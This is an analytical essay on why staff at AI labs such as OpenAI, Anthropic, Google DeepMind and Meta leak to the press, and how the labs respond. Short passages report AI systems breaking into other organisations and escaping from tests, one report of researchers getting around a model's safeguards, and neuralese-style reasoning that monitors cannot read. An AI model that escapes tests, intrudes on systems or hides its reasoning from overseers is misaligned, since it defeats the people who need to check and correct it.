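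*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the disclosure to one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth measures how much thinking a model can do in one step. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little, so Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI was using the technique.

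A leak about safety can harm safety work, whatever the leaker intended. The source may have been a worried researcher who hoped that an outcry would stop OpenAI. But the technique is also commercially valuable, because it gets more performance from a smaller and cheaper model, and rivals learned from the leak that it worked. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni repeat that they were not the source and say that the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to limit such designs together.

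### Memos, rivals and a phone call

The two leaked memos contain no objection from staff. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. The memo's phrase "code red" quickly became a headline. In April 2026 Bloomberg saw a memo about a reshuffle of OpenAI's executives. An employee could have forwarded either memo to please a reporter, and many recipients would have had no complaint about the company.

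OpenAI's leadership could also have planted the leaks. A chief executive who writes to thousands of people has to expect that some of his words will reach the press. "Code red" was an awkward admission that a rival was catching up, but it also showed investors that OpenAI was responding energetically, and the company released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks. Sagar asks whose interests a disclosure serves, but the answer is unclear here because the memo both embarrassed and helped the company. No public evidence shows that Altman or anyone close to him arranged the leak.

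The Q* story is even more ambiguous. Reuters published it on 22 November 2023, just after Altman regained the job the board had fired him from. Two anonymous sources said researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Q* could apparently solve certain school-level mathematics problems, which some at OpenAI took as a sign of much greater capabilities to come. Another anonymous source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Altman later referred to an "unfortunate leak" but declined to explain the project.

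If the letter existed, researchers had raised a safety concern at the highest level before anyone told the press. The story also gave the board a weightier reason for removing Altman than the one it had given in public, and it made OpenAI look close to a breakthrough. The denial could have been what Pozen calls a counter-leak, from someone who wanted to protect Altman or correct the record. Nothing published so far identifies a single motive.

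Conflict among OpenAI's leaders is the most likely explanation for a leak published in November 2026. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman called Denise Dresser in August, eight months after she became chief revenue officer, and told her that her time at the company was ending. Few people could have known about the call unless Brockman or Dresser told them. The leak probably came from executives or people close to them, so it is poor evidence of how ordinary staff felt.

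News stories can also draw on old conflicts. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation that, according to Tech Brew, used memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. The table omits this disclosure because both men had left OpenAI long before. An account of OpenAI abandoning its safety commitments helps Anthropic, which recruits the same researchers, no matter who handed over the notes. The notes could still be entirely accurate, so readers have to judge the documents separately from the motives for releasing them.

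### A larger and more closely watched company

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and around 4,500 by early 2026, so growth alone should have raised its leaks nearly sixfold. Growth matters even more for memos that go to everyone. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a memo to a reporter, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

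With 770 recipients: 1 − 0.999^770 ≈ 54%

With 4,500 recipients: 1 − 0.999^4,500 ≈ 99%

The chance that a memo to the whole company leaks has thus risen from about even to nearly certain without any change in morale. ChatGPT has also made OpenAI famous, which attracts reporters. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has put internal emails and sworn testimony on the public record, and readers can easily mistake these for leaks.

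Some of this attention comes from the company's conduct. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has the most known cases of worrying behaviour, including about a dozen in which its systems broke into other organisations or tried to, though Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who has long criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, called its safeguards very poor but said the other companies were not much better. If he is right, the leaks may overstate how much worse OpenAI's security is than its rivals'.

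The leaks are also a bad guide to how many people object. Six of the ten reports gave some indication of how many people had talked: two for Q*, four for the economic research, ten for the shift towards ChatGPT, one for Astra, two for the September warnings and five for the November ones. That makes 24, though some people may have been counted more than once. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If OpenAI then had between 4,500 and 8,000 employees, 5% to 9% of them signed. The petition is much better evidence of widespread concern than any of the leaks, although signing a petition is easier than risking a job by leaking, and people may sign for different reasons.

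### Which explanation fits?

Dissent best explains the leaks about economic research and long-term research, and probably the one about the GPT-4o tests. Weak internal channels for raising concerns explain part of the September 2026 leak and perhaps the older warnings in the November report. The leaks of the two memos can be explained without either, and the account of Dresser's dismissal looks factional. The motives behind the Q* and Astra leaks remain uncertain because people with opposite aims could have wanted each story out.

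None of the ten leaks provides strong evidence of low trust, but an open letter that current and former lab employees published in June 2024 does. Kokotajlo said several current OpenAI staff endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to an article in the NZ Herald.

Korbak and colleagues write that until their dismissal in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had some reason to praise the old culture, since they were urging OpenAI to restore it, and a safety researcher may get a better hearing than an engineer elsewhere in the company. But their account is compatible with the September leak, because staff can feel free to object and still conclude that objecting is useless. The two employees who wrote to executives complained that their warnings changed nothing, not that anyone had punished them for speaking.

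No single explanation covers all the leaks. Dissent over commercial priorities comes closest, because staff complained in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that OpenAI was putting product launches or its image ahead of testing and research. That pattern is suggestive, but famous leaks tend to involve disputes that make good headlines, and hundreds of quieter disagreements may have ended in compromise. The new reporting process offers a better way to test whether staff leak because internal channels are weak than counting more stories does. The channel is still failing if warnings sent through it keep reaching the press without having received a reply, but if OpenAI had replied with a detailed refusal, the problem is that staff disagree with its answer.

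## Why have some AI labs leaked so little, and does it last?

Some labs seem to leak far less than OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, all have a reputation for keeping quiet. Anthropic is the most useful of the three to study, because it has grown nearly sixtyfold since the start of 2023 and its internal messages have begun to reach reporters.

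### A reputation without a count

No public count of leaks by lab seems to exist, so the reputation of some labs for leaking little rests on impressions, most of which concern secrecy or devotion rather than leaks. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, Lewis-Kraus describes visiting Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in May 2025. The building had no sign outside, outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. A notice at the exit reminded employees to hide their badges. He thinks the company probably needs these precautions, since people sometimes lurk outside with telephoto lenses.

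Guards and hidden badges keep strangers out, but they do nothing to stop an engineer from calling a reporter after work.

The Information's article *The Cult of Anthropic* describes Anthropic's staff as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer's, and reports that some researchers call them "cultish". Manthorpe argues in *Notes on Anthropic* that the company stands out because it has actual beliefs, including beliefs about information control. An employee who believes that some AI research is dangerous in the wrong hands has a reason to keep it secret even if no contract requires it. Devotion could therefore explain low leaking, but neither writer measured how much Anthropic's staff leak.

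### Seven explanations for a quiet lab

The explanations below could all be true of the same lab. They differ in what should happen as it hires more people.

| Explanation | Why there are few leaks | What to expect as the lab grows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Staff agree with the leadership and think secrecy serves the mission | The leak rate rises if recruits care less about the mission, or if believers decide that the leadership has abandoned it |
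| Concerns answered inside | Staff get a reply and don't need a reporter | The rate rises once leaders cannot answer everyone |
| Small size | Few people are there to leak | The number of leaks rises with headcount, but the rate stays level |
| Documents open to few | Most staff know nothing worth printing | The rate falls if the circle stays small |
| Equity | A damaging story would cost the leaker money | The rate rises as staff sell their shares or join at a high share price |
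| Fear | Staff expect the lab to catch and punish leakers | Current staff stay quiet, and people who have left do more of the talking |
| Scarce or friendly coverage | Reporters don't ask, or print little | The rate rises as the lab becomes famous, even for trivial news |

Small size alone could explain why a lab had no published leaks in its early years. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. Lab A, the invented example from earlier, had a leak rate of 0.25%, or one published leak a year for every 400 employees. At that rate, a lab of 85 people would have a leak about once in five years, and a lab of 300 about once in sixteen months. A lab of 5,000 with equally loyal staff would have twelve or thirteen a year.

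Shared belief is the least predictable of the seven because it can either discourage leaks or prompt them. Employees who joined because of a safety promise may be much angrier when the company drops it than those who came for the salary. A company that makes such promises therefore has more employees who would mind losing them. Anthropic's employees faced such a reversal early in 2026, when the company withdrew a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, citing competition and a lack of regulation.

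### Hiring for belief

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted, according to several former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

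Anthropic has tried to keep hiring people who believe in its mission. An engineer told The Information that few applicants get through the company's behavioural interview unscathed, and that recruiters often ask candidates' former colleagues and friends about their character. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an applicant recalled being asked in that interview how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly answered that they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it.

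Candidates can prepare for questions like this, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The interview may therefore increasingly select people who know what Anthropic wants to hear. Two former employees told Axios that the question about money was not part of the interview in their time, though the company says it has always held a culture interview. Perhaps the founders could once take belief for granted and later had to test for it. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

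If a candidate would sincerely accept worthless shares for the sake of safety, her equity will not deter her from leaking should she ever conclude that a leak would make the world safer. Selecting for belief therefore weakens equity as a restraint on leaks.

### Arguing with the chief executive

Anthropic's leaders say the company also gives staff unusually direct ways to argue with them. *‘Argue with Dario’*, a summary of remarks by the company's head of growth, describes "notebooks", which are personal Slack channels where employees write down their thoughts. The company encourages employees to use them to challenge Amodei in front of their colleagues.

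Amodei described his own part on a podcast in February 2026, as reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Every two weeks he talks to the company for an hour about products, geopolitics or the AI industry, using a document of three or four pages. Staff call the event a "Dario Vision Quest", and a large fraction attend in person or by video. He answers questions and also runs a Slack channel where he replies to employees during the week. He said you can be "entirely unfiltered" in a company of people you trust.

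Some employees have likewise told outside critics that staff ask hard questions in these forums and that Amodei gives answers they find compelling. Their accounts are slightly better evidence than his own word. But a compelling answer can satisfy staff whether or not it is right, and nobody outside the company knows how often an objection in a notebook has changed a decision. Bashshur and Oc's review suggests that when people are heard but have no influence, they feel more fairly treated in some cases and less fairly treated in others. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, and mentions critics who think such blunt openness could make employees more guarded.

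If Amodei's description is accurate, surprisingly few of his messages have leaked. Two are known to have reached the press, one in July 2025 and one in March 2026. If he wrote 100 frank messages over that period and 2,500 people could read each one, two leaks would imply that each reader had about a 1 in 125,000 chance of leaking any given message. At the 1 in 1,000 chance used earlier for OpenAI's memos, about 92 of the 100 would have leaked.

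The figure of 100 is a guess, and many of the messages would not have interested a reporter. If only ten were worth printing, each reader's chance rises to about 1 in 11,000, still very low. Reporters may also have received messages and chosen not to publish them. Even so, when a company has so many potential leakers and so few known leaks of this kind, something other than small size or restricted access must be restraining its staff fairly strongly.

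### From 300 people to a listed company

Amodei's openness depends on trust, and he has had to trust many people he doesn't know. Quiroz-Gutierrez put Anthropic's headcount at about 2,500 in the first half of 2026, and Nolan put it at more than 5,000 by late November.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. He based this on the company's age and growth, since it has not published the figure. The headcounts make his estimate plausible. Fortune first ran a version of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in February and updated it in June. If Anthropic had 2,500 employees in February and few of them left, about half of the staff in November had joined in the previous nine months. If it reached 2,500 only in June, the median tenure would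 be less than six months.

Someone who has been at the company for nine months could have heard roughly twenty of Amodei's talks, while an employee in 2021 could have questioned him over lunch. As the company grows, each person also gets less of his attention. If Amodei answered 50 questions a week, an employee could expect a reply every six weeks at a company of 300 people, but only about every two years at one of 5,000. Other managers can answer questions too, but the forums appeal to employees mainly because the chief executive takes part.

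High retention is some evidence that the culture has held. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Amodei credits the mission for keeping staff despite very large offers from rivals. If staff had kept quiet mainly out of fear, more of them would probably have taken those offers. But valuable shares also make people stay, so high retention doesn't show how much they believe in the mission.

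Equity has become a less uniform deterrent to leaking. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Kedrosky points out that recent hires may be in a very different financial position from early ones because they received stock at much higher prices. Suppose two engineers each received $1 million in shares on joining, and the early hire's shares have since risen tenfold while the recent hire's are still worth $1 million. A leak that cut the share price by 1% would cost the early hire $100,000 and the recent hire $10,000.

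Anthropic's stock market listing may weaken its employees' financial reasons not to leak. The market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, and within ten days the value had fallen towards $1 trillion. Compared with swings that large, one embarrassing story is a small financial risk, and staff who hold shares might not notice the loss. But the listing is too recent to have had a visible effect on leaks, and rules about when staff may sell could keep many of them invested for some time.

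### What got out of Anthropic

The table lists six deliberate disclosures and leaves out Anthropic's accidental exposures in the spring of 2026. Both this list and the OpenAI examples are incomplete, so comparing the number of entries would not show which company leaks more.

| Date | What got out | Who could have disclosed it | Main target of the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Amodei's message about investment from the Gulf | Any employee who could read it | Amodei's decision |
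| March 2026 | Amodei's message about OpenAI and the Pentagon | Any employee who could read it | OpenAI in the text, Amodei in the reaction |
| June 2026 | Employees' views on the government's order against two models | Current staff, perhaps with approval | The US government |
| August 2026 | The interview question and Amodei's doubts about recruits | Applicants, former employees and someone who knew his views | Newer employees |
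| October 2026 | A draft AI bill | Anthropic staff, people in Congress or anyone they showed it to | Anthropic's policy work |
| November 2026 | Accounts of a strained safety culture | Three former employees and two people familiar with the company | The leadership |

Amodei's message to Anthropic staff in July 2025 is the best candidate for a leak by someone who objected to the leadership. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates it to 20 July. WIRED, a technology magazine, obtained it soon afterwards. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without that money. He admitted that taking it would enrich dictators. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he called this "a real downside" and wrote that he was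 "not thrilled about it".

Amodei had previously argued in public that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. An employee who had believed him would have had a clear reason to object, and publicity could still have affected the search for investors, which was only beginning. In the message, Amodei acknowledged that investors who might fund later rounds could gain some soft power over the company, and proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could raise without accepting their conditions. He seems to have been answering doubts he expected from staff. If one of them leaked the message after reading that answer, they did so because they disagreed with it, not because they had been given no answer. But the leaker's motive is unknown, and an employee who simply liked talking to WIRED could have forwarded the same text.

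The next message caused much more trouble. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration said it would remove Anthropic from federal systems, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Within hours Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI's approach was "safety theater" and that some statements by its chief executive were "straight up lies". Amodei also insulted OpenAI's employees and supporters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. The Information published the message on 4 March.

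In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised the next day for the tone of the leaked message. He wrote that it "does not reflect my careful or considered views" and that, six days later, it was out of date. He also denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to. The denial is believable because the leak hurt the company. Axios reported in March that the message had put negotiations with the Pentagon in jeopardy.

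The leaker may have shared Amodei's anger at OpenAI, but is just as likely to have objected to it. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and an Anthropic researcher with friends among them could well have resented the word "gullible". Somebody who wanted a settlement with the Pentagon had good reason to keep the message private. In the five days between writing and publication, the leaker may have hesitated, several people may have passed the message along, or reporters may have needed time to check it.

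### Anger at Washington

The June disclosures are easier to interpret. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. The government learned of it and gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline before ordering it to block foreign access to two models. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) draws partly on a source familiar with Anthropic, who complained that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable a security threat.

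The employees' complaint in The New York Times was about Washington and served the company's interests, whether or not the company had approved it, so it isn't evidence of dissent from Amodei. It even suggests that staff and leadership were unusually united, as groups under attack often are.

Threats from outside a lab can also keep its employees quiet. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the government might retaliate for its positions on AI policy through "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff. The government had approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work for an employer temporarily, since the 2021 fiscal year. Workers on these visas can stay for 60 days after losing a job, and the government has proposed abolishing that grace period, so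 being fired for leaking could mean having to leave the country. But even if all 219 still work at Anthropic, they make up only about 4% of its staff, so visas cannot explain much of the company's silence.

### The draft bill and the former employees

The October leak concerned Anthropic's conduct towards Congress. The company had drafted a bill to replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and says it is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the bill in a list of nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied publicly, defending Anthropic's overall record but accepting responsibility for having handled some matters on the list badly, including the bill.

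The leak could have been an employee's protest. Staff who had joined Anthropic to make AI safer had reason to dislike a bill that would override state safety laws. However, Anthropic had shared the draft with Congress, where many people have views on AI and access to reporters, so someone who had never worked at the company may have released it. If so, it was a leak from Congress and would not be evidence about Anthropic's internal channels.

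The November article contains the clearest criticism of the leadership, most of it from former employees. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned in September over safety and said so publicly. On the day of the listing he addressed more than a hundred protesters outside the headquarters.

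So the plainest dissent at Anthropic has come from people who quit and then protested publicly. Hirschman would expect this where good alternatives make leaving easy. Fear would produce a similar pattern, since people who have left no longer risk dismissal. A few former employees still had reason to be cautious, because they had signed non-disparagement agreements with Anthropic that also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. A co-founder said in 2024 that the company was removing such clauses, and at least one former employee has confirmed being released from theirs.

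### Which explanations survive?

Small size and scarce press coverage can no longer prevent leaks at Anthropic, because it is now a large public company covered by reporters from every major business publication. Restricted access never explained why Amodei's messages stayed private, though the company does limit access to its models. Equity and fear probably deter some employees from leaking, but some more than others.

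The remaining explanations are that staff share the company's beliefs and that the company answers their concerns internally. Both fit the low chance that any one reader leaks a message. They are hard to separate because staff who agree with Amodei will find his answers convincing, and convincing answers help keep them in agreement. Most of the evidence for either explanation comes from current or former Anthropic employees.

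Leaks over the next year or two could help distinguish between these explanations. If the leakers are mostly recent hires complaining about pay, workload or the share price, growth has diluted shared belief. If veterans leak documents about broken safety commitments, that would suggest the belief is intact and has turned staff against the leadership. If the leaked messages include questions that Amodei never answered, the forums have become too small for the company. Reporters could make this much easier to judge by saying roughly how long a source had worked there, which would seldom identify anyone among 5,000 people.

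Anthropic's low-leak record has already weakened. In 2023, when the company had 300 employees, a frank message from Amodei reached a few hundred people, most of whom had joined for the same reason. Two such messages have since become international news, and reporters' sources on the company's internal tensions now include some people who know what Amodei privately thinks of his recruits. Nothing yet suggests a revolt, and growth alone would produce a modest rise in leaks.

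### Quiet by design

Safe Superintelligence relies on a different method. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks signals, before entering the office. The company also planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so staff had no product launches to argue about.

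Safe Superintelligence's small size alone could explain why it has leaked so little. If 0.25% of employees leaked each year, a company of 20 would average one leak every twenty years. Internal secrecy also cannot stop leaks by outsiders who deal with the company. In June 2025 news broke that Meta had tried to buy it, and Sutskever soon acknowledged publicly that companies had shown interest. Any of the bankers, investors or Meta executives who knew about the approach could have been the source.

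Google DeepMind is a better test because it employs thousands of people. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former research scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish, with more layers of review and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. The new rules became public through a leak, and they probably prompted it, since researchers build their careers on publications and some of them disliked the rules.

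In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, and Time reported on it that August. Limits on research papers would not have prevented this leak, because the signatories didn't need secret documents to know about the contracts.

Compartments, which let each employee see only what her work requires, protect documents much better than they protect opinions. Suppose again that each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document. If all 5,000 employees of a lab can read it, it will almost certainly get out. If only 50 can, the chance is about 5%, and the lab has far fewer suspects. Compartments work equally well in a lab of 50,000, as long as only 50 people can read the document, whereas Amodei's method requires him to win the trust of each new recruit.

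But the other 4,950 employees then cannot object to the plan because they have never seen it, as most of Google's staff could not object to Dragonfly. If Anthropic responded to its leaks by showing Amodei's messages to fewer people, it would probably have fewer leaks, but most of its staff could no longer argue with him about what he wrote.

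## What happens when a lab cracks down on leakers?

A lab can restrict who can read a document to help prevent leaks. Its leaders can also look for the source after a story appears in the press. Since 2024, both OpenAI and Meta have fired people they blamed for disclosing internal information.

### Two effects of a dismissal

A crackdown reduces leaks if staff come to believe that the lab will probably catch them. The employee in the earlier model stopped leaking when her chance of being caught rose from 10% to 25%. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A few dismissals that everyone hears about may therefore work mainly by persuading staff that the security team is good at catching leakers.

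The same dismissals can have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or useful speech because they fear punishment. How far this spreads depends on how well staff know what the lab forbids. Suppose a safety researcher often discusses her work with an outside evaluator, as her job allows. She values each conversation at 5 and her job at 200. If she thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the lab will treat a conversation as a breach and dismiss her, her expected loss is 1, so she keeps having the conversations. The lab then dismisses a colleague for mishandling information and doesn't explain what he did. The rules haven't changed, but she raises her estimate to 4%. Her expected loss rises to 8, which is more than a conversation is worth to her, so she stops talking to the evaluator.

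A lab could avoid much of this by explaining exactly what the person it dismissed did. But an explanation might reveal the secret the lab wants to protect, or help the person sue.

A crackdown also does not resolve the objection that led to the leak. An employee who no longer dares to leak can resign, sign an open letter, go to a regulator or keep quiet. Within months of OpenAI's dismissals in April 2024, its staff had done each of the first three.

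### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

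Aschenbrenner gave his version in June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. Sharing documents this way was normal at OpenAI at the time, he said. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, and that a lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty to the company.

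OpenAI had already warned him for sending board members his memo about weak security. He also said the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told its board about it before he joined.

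These accounts conflict, and neither side has published a document that would settle the matter. The memo could have been decisive even if the shared document was the official reason. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, by Platformer's count, published an open letter about confidentiality agreements. They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, insiders told the Securities and Exchange Commission and Senator Chuck Grassley, Congress's best-known advocate for whistleblowers, about OpenAI's restrictive contracts. Grassley then pressed the company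 for answers, according to Press Herald (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left OpenAI by August. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. But he blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, not the April dismissals, and said his own worries began before the fight over Altman in November 2023. The dismissals may have added to the discontent, but so did the company's contracts and the shortage of computing power for safety work. The dismissals also did not stop leaks. In July, The Washington Post learned about the rushed GPT-4o tests.

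### Meta's twenty

Meta dismissed more people and was more open about doing so. In January 2025 the company ended its US fact-checking programme, dropped its diversity programmes and announced it would cut about 5% of its staff as low performers. Employees argued about these decisions on internal message boards, and details kept reaching reporters. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Meta was deleting employees' criticism of a new board member.

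Before a staff meeting on 30 January, Meta told employees that it would skip questions that might be unproductive if they leaked. At the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that everything he said leaked, and reporters soon had recordings of the meeting. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then warned staff in a memo that Meta would dismiss leakers, and somebody leaked the memo. In another meeting that leaked, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that people often leak hoping to pressure the company to change, but that leaks were more likely to have the opposite effect.

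On 27 February Meta confirmed to The Verge that it had dismissed "roughly 20 employees" for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. Its spokesman said leaking broke company policy "no matter the intent". Meta had about 74,000 employees at the time, so it dismissed about one in 3,700.

Meta did not name the people it punished or reveal what they had disclosed, and none of them seems to have told their side publicly. Outsiders can't tell whether they were objecting to the January decisions or just liked gossiping with reporters, though Bosworth clearly thought some leakers were objecting. If he was right that leaks make the leadership less willing to change course, leaking was a poor way for Meta's staff to influence decisions. But he had an obvious reason to tell them that, since it would discourage leaks.

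Leaks continued after the dismissals. In June the press obtained Zuckerberg's memo listing the researchers he had hired for a new superintelligence team, and in July The Information published parts of a departing researcher's essay about a culture of fear in Meta's AI division. In August Reuters revealed internal rules that let Meta's chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In September The Washington Post reported that four current and former employees had given Congress documents that they said showed Meta suppressing research on children's safety. Meta denied the allegation.

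Meta may still have had fewer leaks than it would have without the dismissals. Minor leaks could have stopped while people with more serious objections kept leaking, as the choice model would predict if those people valued change more. Nobody has published a count that would test this.

### Balesni, Korbak and Wang

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after searching for the source of The Information's article about its Astra model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells The Wall Street Journal's reporting, the company suspected Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their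 chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the three had reportedly set messages to disappear.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. People use them to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone as well as to hide rule-breaking. An innocent employee who uses them also cannot prove what she wrote. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had let researchers from Redwood and METR examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so it had authorised at least some contact with his organisation.

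On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals" but did not name them (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). A week later each of the three described what the company had told them.

| | The reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and kept his managers informed |
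| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation as it went along |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

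Forlini reports that Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had each broken its policies more than once. According to ABC News, the company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust". The research leader whose memo OpenAI gave to NPR also "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three made in their letter.

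The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Wang admits opening a message she should not have seen, and Balesni and Korbak admit extensive contact with outsiders. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's policies, all of this might be misconduct, though a manager who knew the circumstances might have let it pass. If so, the dispute is about why OpenAI chose to be strict. The claim of repeated violations would matter a great deal if the company had warned the three after earlier ones, but it has not publicly described any violation.

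Korbak and colleagues warn in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The researcher who stopped calling the evaluator is in this position. They also object to internal rumours about a shared board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

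Three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral sources on the mood at a company of thousands, and no staff survey is public. Reuters and The Information both still published leaks from OpenAI in November, though some sources may have been former employees. But the letter is mainly about staff who talk to evaluators with permission. If those conversations stopped while anonymous leaks continued, the crackdown would have deprived OpenAI of useful advice without giving it much secrecy.

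In the latest public development, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers.

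Outsiders still do not know what information changed hands, which rules the three broke, or who gave The Information the Astra story. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being the source, and Wang's stated offence has no obvious connection to Astra. A search for one leaker may have turned up other breaches, in which case the leaker could still work at OpenAI.

### The people who look for leakers

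Large technology companies often have an insider-risk team, which looks for employees who misuse their access. It usually draws on the security, legal and human resources departments. The team can check records of who opened which files, look for unusual copying and interview people who knew about a plan. It also advises on who should have access. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security in this way after it suspected a Chinese rival of copying its models. On some projects, staff had to confirm that a colleague was cleared before discussing the work with them.

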